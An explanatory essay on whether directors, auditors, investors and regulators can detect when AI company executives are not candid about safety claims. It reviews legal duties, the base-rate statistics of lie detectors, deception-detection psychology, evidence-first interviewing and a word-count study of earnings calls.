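# Can boards and regulators detect when AI company executives are not being candid?

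## What candour means and what a detector must do

The directors of an AI company seldom test its models themselves and learn about safety mostly from the executives they oversee. Suppose the chief executive tells the board that a new model has passed its safety review. In this review, the company tests before release whether the model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The launch needs the board's approval, so each director must decide whether to rely on the chief executive's statement.

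Candour here means telling overseers what they need to know to do their job, without false statements, misleading true ones or material omissions. The word became well known in the AI industry when OpenAI (2023) announced the departure of its chief executive, Sam Altman, whom the board judged "not consistently candid" with directors. He returned within a week. Whether anyone can detect a lack of candour depends a good deal on which of these failures has occurred.

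### Four ways a safety claim can fail

The most obvious failure of candour is a false statement. For example, a chief executive reads that the company's model failed its biology test, then tells the board that it passed.

A true statement can mislead as well as a false one can. Suppose an early version of a model did alarmingly well on a test of hacking skill, and the company then dropped that test from the review. An executive who tells the directors "It passed every test in the review" is telling the truth, but leaves them with a false belief about the model's hacking skill. Philosophers call this a palter. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a woman whose boyfriend asks if she has seen her ex this week. She answers, truthfully, that the ex has had glandular fever for a fortnight, even though she went out with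 him the night before.

The chief executive may also say nothing. For example, a model passes its review in March, and the board is correctly told that it passed. In April, the company's own testers find a way around the safeguards. The chief executive reads their report but does not mention it before the board votes in May.

The first case would be a sincere mistake if the head of testing had instead sent the chief executive the results of an older version of the model, which had passed, and the chief executive had repeated them. The directors would hear the same sentence, form the same false belief, and be in just as much danger if they relied on it. The mistake might point to poor management, but the chief executive would have held nothing back and said what they believed.

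So the first case and the last differ only in the speaker's state of mind. Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes so that someone else will believe it. It need not actually be false. A chief executive who says the model passed, but thinks it failed, has lied even if it did pass. Some philosophers allow that a person can deceive by mistake, but many reserve the word for intentional cases. The traditional definition of deceiving also requires success, so a lie that nobody believes deceives no one. Directors have reason to worry about failed attempts too, so "deception" here means trying to make someone believe what the speaker thinks is false. This excludes honest mistakes. Omissions are harder to classify, since keeping people ignorant is arguably different from deceiving them. The distinction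 matters little to a board, because directors who lack a fact they need cannot do their job either way.

A chief executive who announces a pass without ever opening the review is in a grey area between lying and being wrong. Some philosophers count this as deception, because the speaker leads others to believe something the speaker does not believe. Delaware's Court of Chancery has approached the problem through officers' duties. In a 2023 ruling on a claim against a McDonald's executive, it held that an officer must make a good-faith effort to gather the information needed to do the job and report to the chief executive and the board, and may not consciously ignore red flags. The judge was deciding whether the claim could proceed, not whether the allegations were true.

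Proving any of the three failures of candour therefore takes evidence of what the speaker knew. A failed test result shows that the claim was false, but it takes something like a dated email or the minutes of a meeting to show that the chief executive had seen the result. The legal duty to disclose also depends on knowledge. In Washington DC, the D.C. Code's *Standards of conduct for officers* requires officers to tell the board what they know about the company's affairs within their functions, if they also know that it is material to the board. If a statement was true but misleading, the evidence must also show that the speaker understood what the listeners would take it to mean.

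When an executive leaves something out, people also argue over whether the missing fact mattered. The Delaware Supreme Court had to decide this in *City of Fort Myers General Employees' Pension Fund v. Haley* (2020). Shareholders of Towers Watson, a professional services firm, alleged that its chief executive, John Haley, was handling a merger when a large investor in the other company showed him a pay proposal. They put its potential value at more than $140 million over three years, against about $24 million under his existing plan, and said he never told his board. Haley answered that the directors already knew he would run the merged company and that the proposal was not binding. A lower court agreed that a reasonable director would not have found it significant. The Supreme Court disagreed and revived the claim, holding that information is material to a board if it is "relevant and of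 a magnitude to be important to directors" in their decisions. The justices took the allegations as true to decide whether the case could go on, and did not find that Haley had done wrong. If judges can disagree about a fact of that size, directors and executives will disagree about which test results belong in a board paper.

The director therefore has two questions that are easy to confuse: whether the claim is true and complete, and whether the speaker is being candid. A method that looks for signs of lying addresses only the second. It would rightly clear the chief executive who had the wrong results, but the board would still approve a model that had failed. Reading the review itself addresses the first question and catches honest mistakes as well as lies, but it doesn't show what the chief executive knew.

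### Who relies on executives' word, and what they can ask to see

*Private Ordering and Improving Information Flow to the Board of Directors* (O'Hare, 2019) describes how directors of public companies choose little of the information they receive. Most of them work elsewhere. A few days before each meeting they receive a "board book", typically 200 to 300 pages long, which the company's officers prepare and the chief executive approves. If something important happens between meetings, the chief executive decides whether to tell the board before the next one. More than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware, and O'Hare points out that Delaware's corporation statute places no duty on officers to inform the board. Any duty they have comes from court rulings, which O'Hare, writing before the McDonald's case, found unclear.

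Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a director who relies in good faith on an officer's report is "fully protected". But section 220, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, also lets any director examine the company's records for a purpose reasonably related to the position, and a company that objects must prove that the purpose is improper. Shareholders can inspect a much shorter list of documents and must explain what they want and why. The director in the example could therefore ask for the safety review, including the list of tests and the results.

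An audit committee is the group of directors who oversee financial reporting and deal directly with the outside auditor. Its members have the same right to records as other directors, and the board can delegate its powers to them, but they have to know what to ask for. Barclift's *Senior Corporate Officers and the Duty of Candor* quotes the investigators of the accounting fraud at WorldCom, an American telecoms company, who found nothing in the board's slides and papers that should have led the directors to detect the fraud.

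Auditors work under the strictest rule about relying on what people tell them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for the auditors of US public companies. Under its standard *AS 1105*, auditors cannot rely only on asking company staff to support a figure in the accounts or a conclusion that an internal control works. They should trust evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company more than evidence from inside it, and evidence they obtain directly more than evidence they receive second-hand. The PCAOB treats management's signed written representations as evidence, but not as a substitute for audit work. Auditors do not always follow these rules in practice. The SEC, the US markets regulator, noted in its 2022 statement *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* that inspectors kept finding weak responses to fraud risk, including cases where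 auditors had only made inquiries. An ordinary audit covers the financial statements and does not check whether a model passed its safety review.

Analysts, who study companies for investors, have no right to internal records. They can read the company's filings and question the chief executive and chief financial officer on the quarterly earnings call. Both officers must certify that the filings contain no untrue statement of a material fact, but only "based on the officer's knowledge", in the wording O'Hare quotes.

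A regulator can demand what its statute allows. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most capable AI models, bans materially false or misleading safety statements. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), it also requires large developers to write summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and send them to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Developers may black out passages in the documents they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires them to keep the full text for five years.

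### What an alarm is worth

Reading records takes time and expertise, and analysts cannot do it at all. A test that uses an executive's words, voice or behaviour to classify statements as deceptive or truthful is therefore appealing. Such tests rely on cues, which are features of speech or behaviour said to be more or less common in lies than in truthful statements. The probability that a flagged statement is deceptive depends on the test's error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all statements that are deceptive.

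A test that catches 65% of deceptive statements and clears 65% of truthful ones will wrongly flag the other 35% of truthful statements as deceptive. These errors are false positives. If the test is run on 2,000 statements and 5% of them are deceptive, it will catch 65 of the 100 deceptive statements and wrongly flag 665 of the 1,900 truthful ones. Only 65 of its 730 alarms, or about 9%, will be right. Anyone who acted on every alarm would accuse about ten truthful speakers for each deceptive one. With a base rate of 30% instead of 5%, about 44% of the alarms would be right.

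| 2,000 statements | Base rate 5% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive statements flagged | 65 of 100 | 390 of 600 |
| Truthful statements flagged | 665 of 1,900 | 490 of 1,400 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 9% | 44% |
| Share of cleared statements that are deceptive | 3% | 19% |

Both base rates are illustrations, not estimates. An alarm multiplies the odds of deception by the catch rate divided by the false-positive rate, which here is 65/35, or only about 1.9. For an alarm from this test to be as likely right as wrong, 35% of statements would have to be deceptive. At a base rate of 5%, a test with the same catch rate would need to cut its false-positive rate from 35% to about 3.4% to reach those even odds.

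Calling the test "65% accurate" hides all of this, because that figure is the same at any base rate. At a base rate of 5%, a test that never raised an alarm would be 95% accurate.

Researchers often report a different figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Most tests produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more lies but also flags more truthful statements. The AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that the test gives a random deceptive case a higher score than a random truthful one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the 65% test gives only a yes or a no, its AUROC is 0.65. The AUROC does not depend on the base rate, which makes it useful for comparing tests but means a director cannot use it to judge how likely a particular alarm is to be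 right.

### One chief executive or thousands of firms

An investor who screens 4,000 companies can make money from a test this weak. Suppose 5% of the companies are deceptive and the investor avoids every one that the test flags. Among those left, the share of deceptive companies falls from 5% to just under 3%. The investor wrongly passes over 1,330 honest companies but loses little by doing so, because 2,540 others remain to invest in. The investor doesn't need to be right about any particular company.

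A board judging its one chief executive may well start out more suspicious than an investor, because directors tend to question someone's candour after a prompt such as a staff complaint or two accounts that do not match. If the chance of deception is then 30%, an alarm raises it to 44%, and the chief executive is still more likely to be truthful than not.

Whether a 44% chance of deception is enough to act on depends on the action. If a false accusation would harm the company as much as a missed deception, the board should accuse only when the chance of deception is above 50%. If missing the deception would be four times as bad, because the company would release a dangerous model, the threshold drops to 20%. Asking to see the safety review is so little trouble that almost any suspicion justifies it, and for a claim this important a director could reasonably ask even without an alarm.

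A board hears the same person month after month, but using a weak test often probably won't make up for its weakness, because the test is likely to repeat its errors. Suppose the chief executive repeats the claim about the safety review at five meetings and the test raises an alarm each time. If the errors were independent, five alarms would raise a 30% suspicion to about 90%. But Timothy Levine, who studies how people detect deception, reports large differences in how believable people seem, and concludes that for most people an honest manner has no relation to actual honesty. Someone who seems shifty when telling the truth in January will probably seem shifty again in February. If one quirk of manner sets off all five alarms, the last four add no information and the figure stays at 44%, as it was after the first alarm. The test may also clear a smooth but dishonest speaker every time. Under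 PCAOB standards, auditors likewise cannot make up for poor-quality evidence by gathering more of the same type.

Even directors who have known a chief executive for years would need to know which of the executive's past statements were lies before they could learn how the executive sounds when lying. They could find that out only from evidence other than the executive's manner.

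## How well people spot lies by watching and listening

In a typical lie-detection experiment, about 40 people watch 16 strangers speak for just under a minute each. Half of the speakers are lying, and the viewers must decide which ones without being able to check anything. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 reports of such experiments, with 24,483 judges in all. The judges were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Average accuracy ranged from 31% to 73% among the 292 groups that gave truth-or-lie verdicts, and chance accounted for almost half of the variation between groups.

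Bond and DePaulo report that the judges recognised 61% of truthful statements but only 47% of lies. Since they also mistook 39% of truthful statements for lies, a verdict of "lying" from such a judge multiplies the odds of deception by 47/39, or about 1.2. Suppose a director with the same accuracy puts the chance that a chief executive's statement is deceptive at 30%. After hearing the statement, the director should raise that figure only to 34% if it seems like a lie, and lower it only to 27% if it seems true.

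The 54% figure depends on what share of the statements are lies. If only 5% were lies, the same judges would be right 60% of the time, because they recognise truths more often than lies, but they would still miss more than half of the lies. Nearly all the experiments use equal numbers of truths and lies, and *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data with that problem in mind.

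A board cannot solve this problem by finding a director who is a good judge of character. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011), a review of the research, reports that people barely differ in their ability to detect lies, and that those who assess credibility for a living do no better than anyone else.

### Why the cues help so little

People might be bad at spotting lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because the right signs are too faint to use. Surveys suggest the first explanation. When researchers asked people in 58 countries how they can tell that someone is lying, the most common answer in 51 countries was about the speaker's gaze, but looking away is not a valid sign of lying.

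There is also good evidence that the signs of lying are faint. In *Cues to deception* (2003), Bella DePaulo and colleagues combined 1,338 estimates of 158 cues and found that many had little or no link with lying. Liars did tend to tell less plausible, less detailed stories and to speak in a higher pitch. The correlation between lying and the number of details was −0.20, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect negative one.

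To compare the two explanations, Hartwig and Bond measured how closely each cue correlated with actual lying and with judges' verdicts. Judges tended to suspect people who gave fewer details (a correlation of −0.37 between the number of details and being judged a liar), and liars did tend to give fewer. Judges made little use of eye contact (−0.15), despite what people say in surveys. Overall, the cues that made speakers seem deceptive were largely the ones associated with actual deception, with a correlation of 0.59 in one analysis and 0.72 in another. Hartwig and Bond concluded that people rarely rely on the wrong cues and do badly mainly because the cues are weak.

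Teaching directors better cues may achieve little. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So!*, asked 246 people which of 17 features of a story distinguish liars from truth tellers, then had them judge eight statements about bad experiences. On average, participants were right about only five or six of the features. Those who knew more gave slightly higher credibility ratings to true statements but were no better at recognising lies. It also made no significant difference whether people watched a video, heard the audio or read a transcript, so a board probably loses little by taking a report in writing instead of in person.

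Published studies may even overstate how strong the cues are. *Lessons From Pinocchio* (Luke, 2019) used simulations to show that small studies and journals' tendency to publish positive results could have greatly inflated many of the estimates.

The impressions that arouse the most suspicion are also unhelpful in a boardroom. Hartwig and Bond found that judges were most inclined to disbelieve people who seemed incompetent (0.59) or ambivalent (0.49). A chief executive practised at presenting to investors may give neither impression when lying, and a nervous head of testing may come across as incompetent and ambivalent while accurately describing confusing results.

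### The presumption of honesty

Timothy Levine argues in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, and that doubt usually doesn't even come to mind. Levine thinks this is a good habit, because most people are honest most of the time and communication could not work without it. But it also makes people easy to deceive now and then.

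The trigger may be an apparent motive to lie, a shifty manner, an inconsistent story, a conflict with known facts or a warning from a third party. If it is strong enough, the listener looks for evidence, and either finds enough to conclude that the speaker lied or goes back to believing them. On this theory, people uncover most lies well after hearing them, through a confession or evidence that contradicts the speaker.

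Levine suggests that judges score 54% because a few people lie so badly that almost everyone catches them, while the rest lie well enough that judges can only guess. For example, judges would score 54% if they always read 8% of speakers correctly and guessed about the other 92%.

On this theory, the experiments overstate how well people catch lies in ordinary life, because researchers ask participants whether someone is lying, and the question makes them suspicious. A director reading a 200-page board book has had no such prompt. Without one, success at detecting lies in real time "approaches zero", according to Levine (2021) in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*.

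Other psychologists dispute parts of this. Street (2015), in *ALIED*, proposed that people are adaptive lie detectors, who use reliable cues when they have them and otherwise make an educated guess based on the fact that most communication is honest (as summarised by Stel and van Dijk, 2021, in *Response*). Directors would usually believe the chief executive under either theory. But Street's account implies that if directors knew that executives in their industry often misled boards, they would more often guess that the chief executive was lying, even without a trigger in the particular case.

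Researchers also disagree about whether suspicion helps. In *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* (2020), Stel and colleagues made some participants distrustful and found that they became worse at judging both truths and lies, partly because they relied on false cues. Levine replied that suspicion is useful where deception is common or does great harm, provided people apply it to what the speaker said and its context. If that is right, a board that becomes suspicious should check the chief executive's claims, and might do worse than before if it only watches the chief executive more closely.

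The claim that outside evidence exposes most lies has a weakness. People can only describe the lies they discovered, so nobody knows how many went undetected.

### Lies with more at stake

Most of the speakers in these experiments were students with little to lose. A chief executive who misleads the board could lose their career, and that fear might show. DePaulo and colleagues found some support for this idea, with stronger cues to deception when people were motivated to succeed and when they lied about having done something wrong.

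Markey and colleagues (2022) give four reasons to expect stronger cues to lying in emergency calls about homicides, where some callers are the killers. The lie is about something serious, the caller has to fake strong emotions, the caller has little time to rehearse, and a killer is unlikely to know how an innocent caller would behave. The last two reasons hardly apply to a chief executive, who may have had weeks to prepare and has probably given the board many honest reports to imitate.

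Bond and DePaulo found that speakers, including honest ones, look more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed. A truthful chief executive who badly wants the board to approve a launch has that motivation, so watching more closely for signs of strain could lead to more false accusations.

In 2012, Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues studied cues to high-stakes lies in televised pleas for the return of missing relatives. Some of the speakers had murdered the relative they were pleading for. According to the University of British Columbia's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*, four cues together distinguished truthful from deceptive pleas with 90% accuracy: a raised eyebrow, a smile, fewer words and more tentative language.

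ten Brinke, Sprigings and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral detection of emotional, high-stakes deception*, then tried the cues on new cases. Some of the individual cues appeared again, but overall they did no better than chance. A formula that fits one set of speakers can pick up the quirks of those speakers, which is why a test on new people matters so much. Anyone offering a board a list of telltale signs should be able to show that it has passed one.

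### Auditors listening to chief executives

*Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives* (Hobson, Mayew and colleagues, 2017) reports the experiment that comes closest to a boardroom setting. The participants were 31 auditors with an average of 24 years' experience, most of them current or retired partners or directors of audit firms. Each auditor judged four companies from a pool of ten. For each company, they received the financial statements and about seven minutes of an earnings call in which the chief executive answered analysts' questions. Some auditors got a recording and a transcript, and others got only the transcript.

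Five of the ten companies later issued a restatement (a correction of published accounts) and faced a finding of fraud, a regulator's investigation or a class action. The auditors had to decide whether fraud was likely in that quarter.

The researchers told half of the auditors that "cognitive dissonance" was a useful cue, and defined it as the discomfort people feel when they say something they know is untrue. They did not explain how to recognise it. After each verdict, these auditors also rated how much of this discomfort the chief executive had felt.

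Without the instruction, auditors identified 43% of the fraud companies, which is no better than guessing, and cleared 83% of the others. With it, they identified 70% of the fraud companies and cleared 72% of the others. The lower half of the table applies these rates to a company that an auditor already thinks has a 30% chance of fraud.

| | No instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud companies identified | 43% | 70% |
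| Other companies cleared | 83% | 72% |
| Chance of fraud after an alarm, starting from 30% | 52% | 52% |
| Chance of fraud after an all-clear, starting from 30% | 23% | 15% |

So the instruction did not make the auditors' alarms more reliable. Instructed auditors raised more alarms, both right and wrong, and so missed fewer frauds. Hobson and colleagues argue that these auditors also became more discerning, and point out that the fall from 83% to 72% was not statistically significant. But each figure rests on only about 30 judgements, so the experiment could easily have missed a real fall. Better evidence for their argument comes from the sentences that auditors marked as suspicious. Instructed auditors marked 32% of the sentences that concerned the fraud, compared with 21% for uninstructed auditors, while both groups marked about 15% of the other sentences.

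There are several reasons to expect worse results in practice. The auditors knew that half of the companies in the pool were frauds, which gave them reason to be suspicious. The researchers also chose eight of the ten calls because software had found a wide difference in vocal signs of dissonance between the fraudulent companies and the rest. Finally, only five of the companies were fraudulent, so if one or two of their chief executives were the hopeless liars of Levine's theory, they could account for much of the success.

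It is also unclear how much the auditors learned from the voices. Those who had only the transcript did about as well as those who also heard the recording, and everyone had the accounts. The researchers also could not be certain how much each chief executive knew about the fraud, so the experiment measured how well auditors spot troubled companies more than how well they spot lies.

Experience seems to matter in this experiment, unlike in most of the research. Audit students scored 47% on the fraud companies with the instruction and 50% without it. But Hobson and colleagues also describe earlier simulated audit interviews in which business students played the clients. In those interviews, experienced accountants did no better than chance, and training did not help.

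The researchers think auditors scored low without the instruction because they learn not to raise alarms. An auditor who suspects fraud creates extra work, strains relations with the client and may lose the account. "No auditor wants to be seen as crying wolf," Mark Peecher, one of the researchers, said in a University of Illinois news release. Directors who chose the chief executive, and would have to find a replacement, have similar reasons to explain away a bad sign. A reminder to notice signs of discomfort is easy to give and may help them decide which answers to check.

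### Asking before showing the evidence

If the natural cues are too weak, an interviewer can try to make liars and truth tellers behave more differently. Hartwig and Bond judged this a more promising way to improve lie detection than teaching people about cues. Hartwig had already helped develop one such police technique, the strategic use of evidence, in which the interviewer holds back what the police know until the suspect has given a full account. Innocent suspects have little reason to avoid awkward facts, such as having been near the scene. Guilty suspects don't know what evidence the police have, so they tend to omit or deny those facts and contradict it.

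Hartwig and colleagues (2006) had 82 police trainees each interview a mock suspect about a theft. Those trained in the strategic use of evidence judged 85% of the suspects correctly, against 56% for the untrained. If the trained interviewers were equally accurate with liars and truth tellers, their judgment that someone was lying would raise the probability of a lie from 30% to just over 70%. But a mock theft is very different from a boardroom matter, and these interviewers had relevant evidence from the start.

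In the earlier example, a model passed its safety review in March, and the company's testers found a way around its safeguards in April. Suppose an employee tells a director about this, and the director obtains the testers' report and the chief executive's emailed reply to it. The chief executive has not told the board about the finding and does not know that the director has the documents. The technique, adapted to this case, would go as follows.

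1. Before the meeting, the director lists the innocent explanations. The chief executive might have skimmed the report, believed that engineers had fixed the problem, or thought that the finding concerned a different model.
2. The director asks an open question, such as "How has the model done in safety testing this year?", and lets the chief executive finish.
3. The director asks narrower questions that test each innocent explanation without revealing the report. "Has anyone found a way around the safeguards since March? Have the engineers had to fix anything? Which of the testers' reports have you read yourself?"
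4. Only then does the director bring out the evidence, starting with the least specific. The director might first mention having heard that testing continued in April, then show the report, and finally the email. At each stage the chief executive has a chance to explain.
5. The director compares the answers with the documents, and asks the secretary to record both in the minutes.

A chief executive who brings up the April finding in answer to the open question has probably just been slow to report it. One who denies that anyone found a way around the safeguards, and then sees the emailed reply, has much more to explain. The denial might still be an honest lapse of memory, but that is less likely because the narrower questions gave the chief executive several chances to remember.

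The director therefore needs accurate evidence before the interview starts, and the chief executive must not know that the director has it. The evidence must also show what the chief executive knew. An email the chief executive answered shows this far better than one the chief executive only received. The board book is not suitable, because the chief executive approved it.

A director who has no records yet can still ask questions first and request the records afterwards. The director loses the chance to surprise the executive with evidence, but still gets the most useful part, a specific account that someone can check. "Which tests did you drop from the review, and why?" is a better question than "Are you comfortable with the safety of this model?" because the answer can be checked against the records. Levine likewise holds that experts catch lies by drawing out information they can check,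 and that comparing a story with known facts usually reveals more than looking for contradictions within it. Badly chosen questions, however, can push accuracy below chance.

Holding evidence back also has drawbacks. Other directors need to know about the April finding before they vote, and if the model is already in use, waiting for the right moment in an interview could leave people exposed to the fault. A chief executive who discovers the method may become more guarded, even with nothing to hide. The director does not need the interview to decide about the launch, because the April report already shows that the safeguards failed.

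## Word patterns in executives' earnings calls

Investors cannot interview a chief executive the way a director can, but they can read transcripts of earnings calls. When results presented on a call later turn out to be wrong, a computer can compare what executives said on that call with what executives said on thousands of others. Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012) did this in *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, using 29,663 transcripts of US companies' calls from September 2003 to May 2007.

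They treated everything one executive said on one call as a single sample and left out samples under 150 words. That gave them 17,150 samples from chief executives, with a median length of about 2,900 words, and 16,032 from chief financial officers (here "finance chiefs"), with a median of about 1,900.

### Labelling a call as deceptive

Laboratory researchers know who lied because they tell some people to lie, but Larcker and Zakolyukina had to rely on later restatements. They labelled a call deceptive if the company restated that quarter's results and the restatement looked serious. They used restatements announced between 2003 and 2009 and tried four definitions of "serious".

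| Label | What had to accompany the restatement | Share of chief executives' calls |
|---|---|---|
| Nontrivial | A disclosed weakness in financial controls, a late filing, a change of auditor, or a Form 8-K (a notice of a major event, filed with the SEC) | 13.6% |
| Accounting issue | An error in recording revenue or core expenses, with some exceptions, or any irregularity | 9.5% |
| Irregularity | The company's own mention of fraud or irregularity, an official or independent investigation, or a class action | 7.9% |
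| SEC enforcement | An SEC release charging the company or its executives with fraud or a material misstatement | 1.6% |

All other calls counted as truthful, including any by executives whose misreporting nobody had found. The share of chief executives' calls with the "nontrivial" label fell from 20% in 2004 to 4% in 2007, partly because there had been less time to discover problems in the later calls.

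### Theories of lying and lists of words

Larcker and Zakolyukina chose which words to count based on four theories of how liars talk. According to the first, liars feel guilt and fear, so they sound negative, avoid saying "I" and keep their answers short. In the second, inventing a story is hard, so liars should give few details and many generalities. In the third, liars control what they say to avoid giving themselves away. In the fourth, liars lack conviction because they are uncomfortable or never experienced what they describe.

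The theories mostly agree that liars say "I" less, but they conflict on other points. A liar struggling to invent an answer should hesitate, while one who has carefully prepared it should hesitate less than an honest speaker and may talk for longer. Larcker and Zakolyukina therefore did not predict whether liars would use more or fewer words of several kinds. Almost any result would have fitted one of the theories, so the findings do little to confirm any of them. The researchers called their study exploratory.

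Their software recorded the length of each sample and counted words in 18 categories. Many of the word lists came from a standard psychological dictionary. After reading ten transcripts from quarters that companies later restated, the researchers added other lists, including one of phrases that appeal to what everyone supposedly knows. The software ignored word order and context. "Challenging" and "tremendous" are on both the extremely positive and the extremely negative word lists.

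A statistical formula then weighted the count in each category and combined the counts into a probability that the call was deceptive. The researchers fitted the formula to nine-tenths of the calls, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every tenth. They ran this procedure ten times with different random splits.

### What "6–16% better than a random guess" means

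Larcker and Zakolyukina report that the formulas beat a random guess "by 6–16%" in these tests. This figure is the AUROC minus 0.5, in percentage points. It does not mean that the formulas catch 16% more lies, or that any particular share of their alarms is right. The AUROC ranged from 0.57, for chief executives and the "nontrivial" label, to 0.67, for finance chiefs and the "SEC enforcement" label.

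The table shows how reliable the alarms are when the formula flags roughly the highest-scoring tenth of calls.

| | Chief executives, nontrivial | Chief executives, SEC enforcement | Finance chiefs, nontrivial | Finance chiefs, SEC enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Base rate | 13.6% | 1.6% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
| Labelled calls flagged | 14% | 25% | 16% | 27% |
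| Other calls flagged | 9% | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| Share of alarms that are right | 19% | 4% | 22% | 5% |

Of the 274 chief executives' calls that led to SEC enforcement, the formula would flag about 68, along with nearly 1,700 others.

When the enforcement formula for chief executives flags a call, the odds of deception rise by a factor of about 2.5, which would raise a 30% suspicion to 52%. With the "nontrivial" label, the factor is 1.5 and the same suspicion would rise to 39%. An ordinary listener's impression that someone is lying would raise it to only 34%.

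Larcker and Zakolyukina compared their word-count formulas with five models that use accounting figures to find manipulated accounts. The formulas did about as well or better in every comparison but one, in which a model built to predict SEC enforcement scored 0.73 and the formula for finance chiefs' words scored 0.66.

### How chief executives and finance chiefs differed

The two groups of executives shared some cues, but most cues applied to only one group. The table lists the main differences between deceptive and other calls that were statistically significant under at least one label.

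| Kind of word | Deceptive chief executives | Deceptive finance chiefs |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals to shared knowledge ("you know", "everybody knows") | More | More |
| Mildly positive words ("nice") | Fewer | Fewer |
| References to shareholder value | Fewer | Fewer, on weak evidence |
| "They" and "their" | Fewer, under the enforcement label only | Fewer |
| Extremely positive words ("fantastic") | More | No clear difference |
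| Anxiety words ("worried") | Fewer | No clear difference |
| "No", "not", "never" | No clear difference | More |
| Extremely negative words ("awful") and swear words | No clear difference | More, under the enforcement label only |
| Words of certainty and tentative words | No clear difference | More of both |
| Length | No clear difference | Longer |

Larcker and Zakolyukina suggest that deceptive chief executives controlled their speech, since they sounded enthusiastic and unworried, while deceptive finance chiefs let negative feelings show. Different training does not seem to explain the contrast, because chief executives with an accounting background (about 12% of the chief executives' calls) did not talk like finance chiefs.

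No single cue is strong evidence. Chief executives used about 21 extremely positive words per call on average. By the published weights, ten more such words in a call of median length would raise the chance of the enforcement label from 1.6% to about 2.4%. The anxiety cue depends on very few words, because the typical call contained only two.

Some of the cues also reversed between versions of the research. In Larcker and Zakolyukina's 2010 working paper, deceptive chief executives used more third-person plural pronouns, such as "they", and hesitated less. In the paper published in 2012, they used fewer such pronouns and, on weak evidence, hesitated more. The working paper covered only the question-and-answer part of each call, according to Stanford's summary, while the published paper also covered the opening remarks.

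### Could an investor have used it?

Larcker and Zakolyukina also tested whether the scores predicted share returns. Each month they formed an imaginary portfolio of the companies with the highest deception scores and held each company's shares for three months. They compared the portfolios' returns with those expected from four standard influences on share prices. Portfolios based on finance chiefs' words earned 4% to 11% a year less than expected in most versions of the test. Those based on chief executives' words showed no significant shortfall.

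The researchers acknowledge that no investor could have carried out this strategy at the time, because they fitted the formula using restatements that companies had not yet announced. The effect disappeared when they weighted companies by size, so it seems to have come from small companies. It was also weakest for the enforcement label, which the formula predicted best. Poor returns show that something was going badly at these companies, which can happen without anyone lying.

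### Why rehearsal could defeat the method

Word counts are supposed to reveal deception because lying changes how people talk when they have to answer on the spot. But investor relations consultants told Larcker and Zakolyukina that executives sometimes rehearse extensively for these calls, including their answers to likely questions. The researchers concede that heavy rehearsal would make deception "very difficult" for a linguistic model to detect. A rehearsed liar doesn't have to invent details under pressure, so the hesitation and vagueness should fade. If honest executives rehearse too, both will sound equally polished. If someone else wrote the answers, the word counts will partly reflect how that person writes.

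The researchers expected executives' answers to analysts to be more revealing than their opening remarks, which executives usually script. But the opening remarks predicted serious restatements about as well. The researchers favour the explanation that executives deliver even a script in their own manner. Alternatively, the software may have been detecting something constant about the company or its industry, which would affect both parts of the call whether or not anyone was lying.

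Publishing the cues also makes them easier to evade. An executive who knows that "fantastic" raises the score can say "good" instead without correcting the accounts.

### A restatement is not a lie

All of these figures measure how well words predict a type of restatement. They measure the detection of lies only if the executives on the labelled calls knew that the accounts were wrong. Zakolyukina told the student newspaper The Stanford Daily, in *GSB research reveals deception in corporate management*, that the researchers "have to assume" this. The published paper lists this assumption first among its limitations. A finance chief who unknowingly reads out figures falsified by a subsidiary gets the same label as one who falsified them. Even in an SEC enforcement release, the charges may be against the company and not the person who spoke.

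Some indirect evidence suggests that the labels capture intent. The formula worked better for chief executives whose wealth depended more on the share price, and who therefore had more to gain from misreporting. It also worked better as the labels became stricter. But companies that the SEC pursues, or that pay their chief executives heavily in shares, may differ from others in many ways that affect how their executives talk.

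Poor labels are a problem throughout this research. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports on software that looks for deception in text, and found that only 36 used statements whose truth was fully verifiable. In 75 others, researchers inferred who was lying from indirect signs, such as a court's decision or the opinion of human judges. A restatement is also an indirect sign.

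The software may also have learned to recognise individual executives. A company that misreports usually does so for several quarters, and Larcker and Zakolyukina split their calls at random, so they could have used one deceptive call by an executive to fit the formula and another by the same executive to test it. If that executive always says "you know", the phrase would look like a sign of deception.

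To test whether personal style explained the results, the researchers compared each executive's word counts with the same person's average on earlier calls that had no deceptive label. The formulas still did better than guessing, by 6 to 14 percentage points for chief executives and 6 to 12 for finance chiefs, so personal style probably does not fully explain the results. But appeals to shared knowledge, which had been among the most consistent cues for both groups, were no longer significantly linked to deception. Deceptive chief executives now said "I" less and "no" or "not" more, neither of which had been significant before. The phrases a director might listen for therefore depend partly on which comparison is used.

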